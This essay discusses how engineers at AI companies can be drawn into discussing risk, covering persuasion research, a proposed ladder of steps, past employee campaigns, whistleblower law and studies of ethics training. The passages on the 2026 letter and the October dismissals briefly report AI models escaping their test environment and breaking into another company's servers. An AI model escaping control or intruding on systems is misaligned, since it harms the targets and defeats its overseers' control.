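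Nobody is sure why agreeing to a small request sometimes makes people more likely to agree to a later one. According to self-perception theory, someone who does a small favour starts to see herself as a person who does such things. A first request that took more effort should then work better, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports no such pattern. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews six possible processes, including a wish to be consistent, conformity to what others do, and reactance (resistance to pressure). In an experiment reported in *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), the second request came either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or someone new. Agreement rose in all but one of the four combinations, so a small first request doesn't always help.

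Coming to a talk might therefore make the training-cost engineer a little more likely to help with an estimate later. It probably won't get her to sign something she disagrees with. Most of these experiments also involved strangers asking for favours, but she knows the organiser and will notice if his requests keep growing.

Organisers have little reason to avoid easy first steps for fear that people will stop there. Some worry that an engineer who has been to a talk will feel she has done her share, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In Ferguson and colleagues' review, a good deed reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured later bad behaviour, such as cheating, and not in those that measured willingness to do another good deed. The best-known licensing result also shrank from 0.87 standard deviations to 0.15 when several laboratories repeated the study.

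### Conversation and what people think others believe

Going to a talk together also gives people something to discuss on the way back. In *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) studied whether talking with friends and family changes what people believe. They surveyed 1,263 American adults in early 2015, and 72 percent of them responded to a second survey about seven months later. Both surveys asked how often people discussed global warming with family and friends, and what percentage of climate scientists they thought accepted that humans were causing it.

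People who said in the first survey that they talked about the subject more gave higher estimates of scientific agreement in the second, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier estimates. People who began with higher estimates also went on to talk more, and Goldberg and colleagues call this two-way relationship a feedback loop. Both effects were small. A difference of one standard deviation in discussion went with a later difference of 0.08 standard deviations in perceived agreement, and the reverse figure was 0.10.

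The effects on people's own beliefs were smaller still. Through perceived agreement, discussion raised belief that global warming is happening by an estimated 0.015 standard deviations, and belief that humans cause it by 0.025. The study also couldn't establish cause and effect, despite its title, because nobody assigned people to discuss the climate or not. For example, someone whose daughter had started a degree in environmental science might both discuss the climate more and learn more about it.

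The survey asked about scientists' opinions rather than those of friends or neighbours, but people misjudge one another's views too. The Los Angeles Times' *Want to do something about global warming?* (2019) reports that Americans guessed on average that 54 percent of other Americans thought climate change was happening, when the true figure was 69 percent. Talking would probably correct such guesses, but the panel study did not test this.

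Engineers on a team can also learn facts from a conversation with someone they know, including facts about what others think. The main difference from climate change is that AI experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, while climate scientists largely agree that humans are warming the planet. A colleague who reports only the alarming estimates would give the team a false impression of consensus, so he should mention the low ones too.

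Another of the study's results should make him cautious. Increases in discussion of global warming were associated with increases in worry, but not directly with stronger belief that it was happening or that people caused it. If the same is true of AI, a team that discusses it every week may become more anxious without understanding the risk any better.

### A ladder of steps

These findings suggest starting with a step that takes little time and carries no risk, and asking people to do more only after they have shown that they want to. The steps below are a proposal for a team of ten. The numbers are judgements, and no study has tested the sequence.

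| Step | Sign that it has worked | Sign to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two colleagues attend or watch a talk together | The one who was invited mentions it again without a prompt | She declines twice, or changes the subject |
| 2. Four or more meet for one lunch, on condition that enough say yes | Somebody disagrees aloud and still wants another lunch | The same two people do all the talking |
| 3. The group opens a chat channel to the whole team | Someone other than the organiser starts a discussion, and a sceptic replies | The organiser has written nearly all the posts for a month |
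| 4. The team adds one question about wider effects to its design reviews | A colleague asks it when the organiser is away | People give the same stock answer every time |
| 5. Two or three people produce something useful, such as an estimate of what a run will cost in three years | The testers reply to it or ask for more | It misses two deadlines and nobody minds |
| 6. Several people put a question to management, with their names on it | Each signer can explain the question and the best reason not to ask it | Someone has signed to please a colleague |

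The signs depend on what other people do without the organiser. If he counts only attendance, he can fill a room with friends and learn nothing about the team. At step 6, he might also count a favourable reply from management as success, but that would show only whether the question persuaded managers, not whether the people who signed it had thought it through.

The steps are in this order because each exposes people more than the last. Suppose the ten engineers have thresholds of 0 to 9 for joining a channel, and each needs one more person with her to sign a question than to join. Their thresholds for signing are then 1 to 10, so nobody signs first, although all ten joined the channel. A promise to send the question only if enough people agree wouldn't help, because any group of signers would include someone who wanted a larger group. The organiser has to make signing less risky, perhaps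 by asking the director to invite questions from the team or by choosing a question that management might be glad to answer.

He loses little by waiting a month for the right sign before taking the next step, since Dillard and colleagues found that the gap between requests made no difference. If he sees a sign to stop, he can go back a step or leave the matter alone. Two people who enjoy discussing a talk can keep doing so without ever opening a channel. A team may also reach step 5, find that cheap runs will not help small companies much, and drop the subject for good reason. Even step 6 involves much less than an employee campaign, and signing a question doesn't commit anyone to joining one.

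### Social pressure and reasons

Every mechanism described here could spread a mistaken view as easily as a sound one. For example, an engineer who joins a channel because nine colleagues already have would join just as readily if all nine were wrong about the risks.

Following colleagues can be reasonable. If three engineers whose judgement a colleague respects give up their lunch for a talk, that is some evidence that it is worth an hour, and she risks little if it is dull. It is much weaker evidence that the speaker is right, especially if two of the three went only because the other one did. An organiser can therefore let people see who is coming, but should not use the number of attendees as an argument about the risk. Hearing that eight colleagues are worried may reassure someone who has been afraid to speak, but a sceptic won't learn from it which of her reasons is wrong. Organisers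 can also have people write down their answers before a discussion, as Google's facilitators did to restrain senior staff, to help keep the first speaker from deciding everyone else's opinion.

Secrecy makes the pressure worse. The confederates in the naming experiment hid that they were working together, and Centola and colleagues note that governments can use confederates too. They cite research arguing that the Chinese government gave people incentives to join social media discussions anonymously and steer them away from shared grievances. Three engineers who secretly agree to bring up AI risk at every lunch would be doing something similar on a small scale. If they instead say openly that they have been reading about the subject together and would like others to join, colleagues can take this into account when judging their enthusiasm.

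Organisers should be open about what a small request may lead to. One who invites people to a talk because he wants their signatures in six months could write in the invitation, "Some of us may later put a question to the director. Coming on Thursday doesn't commit you to that." This may weaken the foot-in-the-door effect, but any signatures he loses would have come from people who didn't know they would be asked to sign. A peer, not a manager, should send the invitation to the whole team, including sceptics.

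Leaving should be as easy as joining. The organiser can avoid keeping an attendance list or asking people why they stopped coming. If the group is sending a signed question, the organiser can give everyone two days to withdraw their names privately before it goes out, and never circulate a list of who hasn't signed.

The drawback of making it easy to leave is that people who joined because others had may leave when others do. Suppose all ten engineers in the first team are in the channel, so that each sees nine others, and they apply the same thresholds to staying as they did to joining. If the engineer with a threshold of 3 leaves, the one with a threshold of 9 sees only eight others and leaves too. The engineer with a threshold of 8 then sees only seven, and the departures continue until only those with thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 remain. An organiser might try to prevent this by making it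 more awkward to leave, but the six who followed their colleague out had been there because others were, and keeping them would only have made the channel look more popular than it was. The three who remain are enough to produce the estimate for the testers.

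## When technical employees acted together

Technical employees have sometimes done much more than send a signed question to a director. Four campaigns between 1981 and 2026 began with a few people and grew to include hundreds or thousands.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, who had helped to build the forerunner of the internet, and Laura Gould started an electronic mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. Both were computer scientists at Xerox PARC, a Californian research centre where much of the modern personal computer originated. Joining took little effort, since colleagues could read the messages at their desks without replying. Those colleagues also had a professional reason to be interested. In June 1980 a faulty chip had made American warning systems report Soviet missiles that didn't exist, and computer scientists understood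 better than most people how that could happen.

Readers of the list began to meet, and in 1982 they took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Chapters formed in other cities. They asked the government not to base nuclear decisions on computer systems that nobody could fully test. Their best-known target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the government on the shield's computing. He argued that nobody could trust the software because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. That October CPSR's Boston chapter helped stage a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with two speakers on each side.

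The panel Parnas had left agreed that the software would be difficult to write but, unlike him, concluded that engineers could do it if the whole system were designed around the software's limits. The Clinton administration ended the programme in its original form in 1993. By then CPSR had turned largely to privacy and other civil liberties, and it dissolved in 2013.

Most CPSR members gave up only their evenings, though Parnas resigned from a consultancy that paid $1,000 a day, and researchers who lived on military grants had some reason to be nervous. CPSR addressed its demands to the government, so an engineer at Xerox could join without opposing her own employer. Employees in the next two campaigns had to oppose theirs.

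### Google's letter against Project Maven

In 2017 Google took on part of Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and few employees knew about it. Early in 2018, as Bloomberg later reported, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature that Google needed for more sensitive military contracts. Other employees discussed Maven on internal message boards, and in March the news site Gizmodo made the contract public.

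Employees then circulated a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The signers asked him to cancel the project and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. When the New York Times published the letter in April, about 3,100 people had signed. The number later reached about 4,000, roughly 5 percent of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company. About a dozen employees resigned.

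On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The signers had asked for more, since the contract still ran to its end date and other military work remained possible. The Pentagon continued Maven through other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

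In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then designated the company a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI were reportedly in talks to accept the deal that Anthropic had turned down. The employees were trying to keep their companies from undercutting a competitor, whereas those who protested in 2018 had asked one company to stop.

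### Amazon Employees for Climate Justice

Late in 2018 a small group of Amazon employees used the shares they had received as part of their pay to file a shareholder resolution asking the board for a plan on climate change. A few people could do this without a manager's permission or much support from colleagues. Two designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, became the group's best-known organisers.

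In April 2019 the group published a letter to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, and the board. More than 8,700 employees eventually signed it under their own names. Shareholders voted the resolution down in May. The group then called a walkout for 20 September and made its demands more specific: zero emissions by 2030, no more cloud contracts tailored to oil and gas companies, and no money for politicians who denied climate change.

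The day before the walkout, Bezos promised that Amazon would reach net zero carbon by 2040 and said it had ordered 100,000 electric vans. Organisers said about 3,000 people still walked out in Seattle. Amazon kept its oil and gas customers. It reported emissions of about 51 million tonnes in 2019 and about 71 million in 2021, after the pandemic had greatly increased online shopping.

The organisers at Amazon faced harsher consequences than the leaders of the Google letter had. In January 2020 more than 350 employees publicly criticised Amazon, deliberately breaking its communications policy because it had warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for speaking to the press. In April it dismissed Cunningham and Costa, who had been arranging an online meeting between office and warehouse staff about working conditions in the pandemic. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal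 policies. Tim Bray, a vice president, resigned in protest. In 2021 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labour law, found merit in the two women's complaint, and Amazon settled by paying their lost wages and posting a notice about employees' rights.

The group survived them, and in November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed its letter about the speed of the company's AI development, this time anonymously.

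### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint action by AI employees so far came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni from October 2026, credits Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, with coining "pacing", a term used in the action.

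The word "pacing" was a modest first step, but it made the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) easier to sign. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, argues that it let people sign who would have balked at "pause" or "shutdown". The letter also describes the dangers only in general terms and asks for preparation, not an immediate change of speed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some coverage missed the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down now. In *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) wrote that staff had urged the government to slow AI down.

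The reported number of signatures rose after launch. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the launch figure. The statement's site soon listed 1,171, Zvi counted 1,224 a day after publication, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted 1,324 in early August. Zvi also reproduces a tally of the share of each company's employees who signed. Its percentages are rough because it divides the launch-day signatures by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

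| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Senior people signed at a higher rate than everyone else. The senior signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signers didn't all hold the same view. The Decoder quotes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He was describing a remedy for pluralistic ignorance, because each signer could now see that more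 than a thousand others shared the concern.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost at once. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google didn't immediately reply. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. By late November OpenAI had admitted evaluators whom Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded". It had also published a measure of how well its models predict text over time, and proposed that companies use it to track the pace of progress. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei then published an essay on what AI legislation should contain and on steps Anthropic had taken on its own. None of this visibly slowed the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by 19 November, the day Anthropic went public.

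The signers had addressed their request to Washington, where progress is harder to trace to them. Senators were calling for action in late November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Around the beginning of December, the podcaster Rob Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He says Anthropic had been quietly promoting the bill, which would let the government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to one court in Washington and proved an imminent risk. The order to halt would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin campaigns on this subject and the bill was a draft, but his account is a reason to look at what a company lobbies for as well as what it endorses.

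Employees also acted on their own after July. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September with a warning about the dangers of AI, pledged in November to donate his equity. Three OpenAI safety employees published their letter in October, after the company dismissed them. Signing the July statement had carried few downsides for people, because two of the main employers agreed with it. The three OpenAI employees don't claim that the statement played any part in their dismissal.

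### What the campaigns caused

It is hard to tell how much a campaign influenced what its target did afterwards, because we don't know what the employer or government would have done without it. We can't observe, for example, what Google would have done in 2018 if its employees had kept quiet. Looking at when the target acted and what other pressures it faced helps a little in judging the campaign's effect.

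| Later decision | Reason to credit the employees | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Strategic Defense Initiative in its original form, 1993 | CPSR and Parnas had made software a central part of the debate | Cost, physics problems with the weapons, and the end of the Cold War |
| Google drops Maven, 2018 | The announcement went first to staff, two months after the letter became public | Bad publicity; the existing contract was small, so dropping it cost little at the time |
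| Amazon's climate pledge, 2019 | Bezos announced it the day before the walkout | Investors, customers, and rivals with earlier targets; Amazon had said in February that it would publish its emissions |
| AI companies support pacing, 2026 | Endorsements came within a day or so | The hacking incident; executives who already agreed and signed |

The case that employees changed a company's course is strongest at Google. The company had wanted more military work, its staff were the loudest critics, and it changed course within weeks. Even there, the campaign probably changed policy for several years, not permanently. When Google dropped its pledge in 2025, it cited global competition over AI, a pressure the 2018 letter had not removed.

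The walkout at Amazon probably affected when the company announced its climate plan more than what the plan contained. Amazon could not have designed a 20-year plan and ordered 100,000 vans in the eleven days after employees announced the protest. But some of the same employees had been pressing the board since the previous winter, so they may have influenced the plan's contents too.

The 2026 statement is the hardest to judge. On the day it appeared, Altman said the world might have to pace AI, but he was talking about the escaped models. Anthropic cited research it had published in June to explain its support. When a chief executive signs his employees' letter, the letter can't be what persuaded him, but it may still have made it easier for him to state his view publicly and harder to retract it.

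### Concern without power

Critics of this approach argue that helping engineers think about risk changes little if they have no power to act on their conclusions. IT Brew reports that over half of the 421 developers in the survey had already regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

Widder and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. One of their interviewees had to write software that rounded off the coordinates of houses when deciding who could buy flood insurance. He had been flooded himself and saw that the rounding would wrongly refuse some people. He suggested that the software answer "maybe", rather than yes or no, for houses near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He had noticed the problem, understood it and offered a simple solution, so more ethical training would have added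 nothing.

Another respondent took his concerns to executives, started an ethics discussion group, and left after seeing no progress. Others couldn't risk leaving. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B work visa who quits has only a short time to find another job before he must go home. One interviewee could afford to resign partly because he had inherited life insurance money when his father died. Some people found it awkward to object to a boss they liked.

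*It's about power* doesn't cover employees at large AI companies well, since only one interviewee worked for a technology giant at the time, and he didn't discuss his concerns there. AI researchers are scarcer and richer than most of the interviewees. But they also have more to lose, and the concerns at issue are about the company's purpose, the kind Widder and colleagues found hardest to resolve.

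A second argument explains how this could happen even in a company full of conscientious people. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay, points out that a company can't lose more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for its finances. A company that cared only about money would therefore release a model with a 2 percent chance of destroying the world rather than delay it and run a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt.

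The company's employees presumably care about more than money, but the essay describes ways their wishes might not count. The company can hire people who already believe the risk is small. It can confine worrying results to one team. It can also rely on a lone objector losing her job while the release goes ahead, which gives each member of a ten-person team a reason not to refuse first, even if all ten would refuse together. Ordinary hiring and division of labour could do this without anyone meaning harm, which makes narrow job roles a worse problem than inattention alone.

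The essay offers these as possibilities and doesn't measure how much any of them matters. An OpenAI employee who discussed it online had a more mundane explanation. He thought that most of his colleagues, as in any company, had no strong beliefs about where the technology was going, and that people who worried about extinction mostly left because they felt sidelined. He knew of only one person whom the company had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and he called that case complicated. He wrote this before the dismissals of October 2026.

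Engineers have little power individually but a good deal together, which answers both arguments. Widder and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. One of their interviewees pointed out that management can ignore one ultimatum but not the loss of a large group of employees. Hardly any of the others had thought of acting together. Only two mentioned unions, and one of those had tried to organise by himself. Wiblin adds that AI companies fear their staff will decide that they are "the bad guys", because they would then struggle to keep and recruit people. He also thinks pressure on the companies has achieved a remarkable amount for so little effort, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over a large company. Amazon's employees acted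 as both workers and investors when they filed their resolution.

Opposition from about 5 percent of the workforce, a dozen resignations and a lot of press coverage were enough to sway Google when the disputed contract was small. They might not be enough where the disputed work is the company's main business. Palantir's chief executive has said that some of his favourite employees left over its work for US immigration enforcement, but the contract continued. Employees' leverage may also be temporary. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to worry about losing them.

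The objection is also weaker than it seems, because people can't act together on a concern they have never formed or mentioned. Some of Widder's participants searched the staff directory for others who shared their worries and set up discussion groups, and one said finding such people made her feel "so much more grounded". These groups didn't give anyone a vote on the company's plans, but colleagues who have talked for six months know who would sign a letter and which demand they could all defend. The nine engineers who refused to build Google's security feature must have talked to one another first.

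### Dismissals and what employers give as the reason

Employers who dismiss an organiser usually cite a rule about information or communication. Google did so in November 2019, when it fired four employees active in internal protests and accused them of searching for and sharing documents outside their jobs. The four said Google was punishing them for organising. Amazon also cited such a rule in 2020. In April 2024 Google gave a different reason, workplace disruption, when it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

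The OpenAI case of October 2026 follows the same pattern, and the two sides still give conflicting accounts. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents came to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to inspection. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had opened a confidential email to an executive whose inbox she could see because of a recruiting task. She says she opened it by accident, reported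 it within minutes, and had already asked for her access to be removed.

OpenAI denies that it fired the three researchers over safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note from OpenAI's research leaders, who say that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They add that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI didn't publish the evidence, since it generally keeps employment matters private. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that the three fear the affair has discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

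An outsider can't tell whether the company found something serious that it can't discuss or applied a loose rule strictly to people it found inconvenient. The effect on colleagues is the same either way. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is left guessing where the line is. Engineers will probably avoid anything that might be close to it.

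### What the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most to an engineer at an AI company, and each was written for a narrower purpose than letting her warn the public. The table gives their main provisions, but anyone with a real case should see a lawyer before acting.

| Law | Whom and what it protects | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| US National Labor Relations Act (1935) | Most private employees, with or without a union, who act together over pay, conditions or other interests they have as employees | Managers, supervisors and independent contractors; one person acting only for herself; protests purely about a product's effect on society, in many cases |
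| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of developers of the largest AI models whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company | Engineers with other jobs; contractors; disclosures to journalists, the public or an outside evaluator; smaller harms |
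| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019), extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of listed EU laws inside the company or to an authority, and in limited cases to the public | Dangerous conduct that breaks no listed law; joint letters that report no breach |

The labour law is the one most relevant to joint letters, but its protection depends on what the complaint is about. If ten engineers complain together that unrealistic launch dates force them to work all night, the law protects them. If they complain that cheap training runs endanger people in other countries, it may not, because the complaint isn't about their own working lives. A letter that also asks for protection for staff who raise safety concerns is more likely to be covered. The labour board can order an employer to take people back and pay their lost wages,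 but it can't fine the employer. The remedy is also slow. Cunningham and Costa waited almost a year and a half for their settlement.

SB 53 directly addresses societal-scale risk. It defines catastrophic risk to include an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous channel for reports and update them each month on what has happened to their reports. But the training-cost engineer isn't responsible for assessing safety, so the act probably doesn't protect her from retaliation. If she discovers that her method makes a dangerous model affordable, she would do better to take it to a tester, who is covered. An older California law protects her if she reports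 something she reasonably believes is illegal, but a fall in training costs doesn't break any law. Wiblin says the draft federal bill would also cancel most of California's flagship AI legislation.

The European rules cover more people and, unusually, some public disclosures. An employee may go public if she has reported a breach and the authorities haven't acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so skipping the assessment breaks the law and an employee can report it, but she may have nothing to report if the company does the assessment and then takes a risk she thinks is reckless. The details also vary between countries, because each carries out the directive through its own law.

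### What confidentiality forbids

An engineer's contract normally forbids her to disclose trade secrets and other confidential information, even after she leaves. At an AI company, this covers source code, model weights (the numbers that a model has learned), training methods, unreleased products, test results and security flaws. A good motive alone doesn't make a disclosure lawful. US law makes an exception for someone who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but the exception doesn't cover posting the same document online.

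South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside the company. Shortly before, OpenAI had stopped asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned.

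Confidentiality duties rarely prevent the activities that most teams would consider. Colleagues can discuss published research, news reports and their own opinions at lunch. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no company secrets, and the Maven letter's central demand revealed none. Within the company, the training-cost engineer can normally send her estimate of future costs to the testers, though she should check who has access before posting it in a channel for 2,000 people.

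She has to be more careful with outsiders, including people her company has invited in. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and by his account the policies for doing so were still being written at the time. Before she shares anything with an evaluator or a colleague at another company, she can ask her manager to confirm by email what she may discuss, with whom and until when. If he replies only in speech, she can write down what he said and send it to him.

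## Checking whether thinking or conduct changed

After six months of talks and lunches, an organiser usually has an attendance list and perhaps some ratings, but cannot tell from these whether anyone now thinks or works differently. People who came could spare the hour, though some may have come to please a friend, and the ratings show only whether they enjoyed it. A speaker who assures a team that its work is harmless might score 4.8 out of 5, while one who points out that nobody tests the team's cheapest models might score 3.1 and cause a change in the next design review. Even after more than 70 workshops, Google's facilitators had no formal measure of outcomes.

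### A measure for each result

Awareness, a considered view and changed conduct need separate measures, because an engineer can show one without the others. *Training Watchdog Engineers* (Cech, 2021) similarly distinguishes recognising a duty in the abstract from acting on it.

To measure awareness, an organiser has to see whether an engineer notices a risk before anyone mentions it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, did this by asking machine-learning engineers to think aloud while working with an unfamiliar set of facial recognition images. Some also had a datasheet, a document explaining how a dataset's makers collected it and what it is suitable for. Those engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

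A company could give the training-cost engineer a two-page proposal for a new way to make runs cheaper and ask her to comment as she would in a design review. She passes if she raises, unprompted, an effect on people other than the company and its customers. The organiser needs two proposals of similar difficulty, one for before the talks and one for after, and half the engineers should get them in the opposite order in case one is easier. He also has to give this task before asking any question that mentions risk. The engineers Lee and colleagues observed discussed ethics readily once asked, so a prompt can make people look more aware than they are.

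To test whether she has a considered view, she could spend 20 minutes writing the strongest case that cheaper training makes a catastrophe more likely, and the strongest case that it doesn't. Two colleagues who disagree on the question then mark the answers without knowing who wrote them or when. Each marks the case for his own side from 0 to 3, where 3 means he would be content to have the writer argue it for him. Her score is the lower of the two marks, so a strong case for one side can't make up for a weak case for the other, and her own opinion doesn't affect the score.

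An assignment in a University of Michigan course comes close to this. *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes how students wrote a newspaper opinion piece of about 750 words that had to include one or two counterarguments. But each student also had to choose an engineering issue that worried them and call for action on it, so a student who looked into an issue and decided the fears were overblown would have had to pick another.

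Changed conduct should leave a record that another person can find, such as a new limit in a design document, a review comment that altered a decision, or a transfer to another team. The organiser should write down what will count as a change before starting. Dropping a precaution after finding it useless should count, but adding a sentence about "wider effects" without changing the design should not. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* used a yes-or-no question about new actions, which left Gates's interviewees to judge both what an action was and what had caused it. A better question is "What did you do, where can I see it, and what would you have done otherwise?"

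### A code of ethics and 11 decisions

Many companies and professional societies try to influence conduct with a written code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

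Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half of them, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Participants then considered 11 scenarios, seven of them based on questions that developers had posted online. In one, they could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. For each scenario, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

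The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, among either students or professionals. For example, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would build the test-cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. The researchers also checked whether students had opened the code or spent time on the company's background page. Excluding the two who had done neither didn't change the result.

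A survey of attitudes can't replace a measure of conduct. Of the same 105 professionals, 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 were willing to cheat the test.

McNamara and colleagues did not show that codes are useless. Their comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code adds to a general reminder. The groups were also small. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of the others, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the 11 scenarios tested. Participants also only said what they would do, which is easier than doing it.

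The researchers were more interested in the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of them would build the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their decisions with well-known cases might work better than a code of ethics. The idea is reasonable, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to hear about Volkswagen. Students who follow such news may already have been more careful, or may have known which answer looked bad.

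### Training that engineers remember

Cech and Finelli studied whether the effects of training last for years. *Learning to prioritize the public good* draws on their survey of over 500 practising engineers. *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, an article Cech co-wrote for The Conversation, reports that the surveyed engineers with formal training were 30 percent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52 percent more likely to have taken action. They were also more likely to understand their responsibility to the public and to think that engineers should solve such problems together.

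These percentages are relative. For example, if 20 percent of untrained engineers had noticed an issue, 26 percent of trained engineers would have. The difference in noticing probably explains part of the difference in action, since people rarely act on an issue they haven't seen.

In the University of Michigan's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), Cech suggests why training outside engineering classes seemed to matter so little. Companies have reasons not to offer training that would lead engineers to question their work, and many engineers never join a professional society or take its training. But when the lessons are part of a technical course, students learn that the subject matters to their performance.

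The article in The Conversation says that ethics training "seems to work", but the survey shows only an association, which could have other causes. Students who already cared about the public may have chosen courses that covered it. An engineer who has faced a dilemma at work is more likely to remember a lecture about dilemmas. Colleges that teach the subject may send more graduates to employers where people can raise concerns safely. Comparing trained and untrained employees can also hide a real effect. If companies mostly run ethics training after a scandal, trained employees will tend to work in places with bad habits, and the training will look useless even if it helped.

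An earlier survey addressed one of these problems by giving everyone the same imaginary case, so differences in what had happened to people at work couldn't distort the comparison. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech and Finelli asked 120 engineers recruited through an online work platform to respond to a dilemma in which a supervisor falsified data about a phone camera. Those who reported undergraduate training in public welfare responsibility were less likely to call the matter irrelevant to their work and less likely to feel uncomfortable about reporting it.

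This study randomly assigned the version of the dilemma (toxic materials, for instance, or a camera that failed to recognise some skin tones), but not the training. Participants also reported their training earlier in the same survey, so someone who had just said she learned about public welfare might have felt she should answer accordingly. It is also unclear which answers are better. Cech and Finelli saw the belief that such dilemmas are common as a way of playing the incident down, and they correctly predicted that trained engineers would be less likely to hold it. But they also cite a study in which nearly three quarters of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma, so an engineer who calls them common may simply be right.

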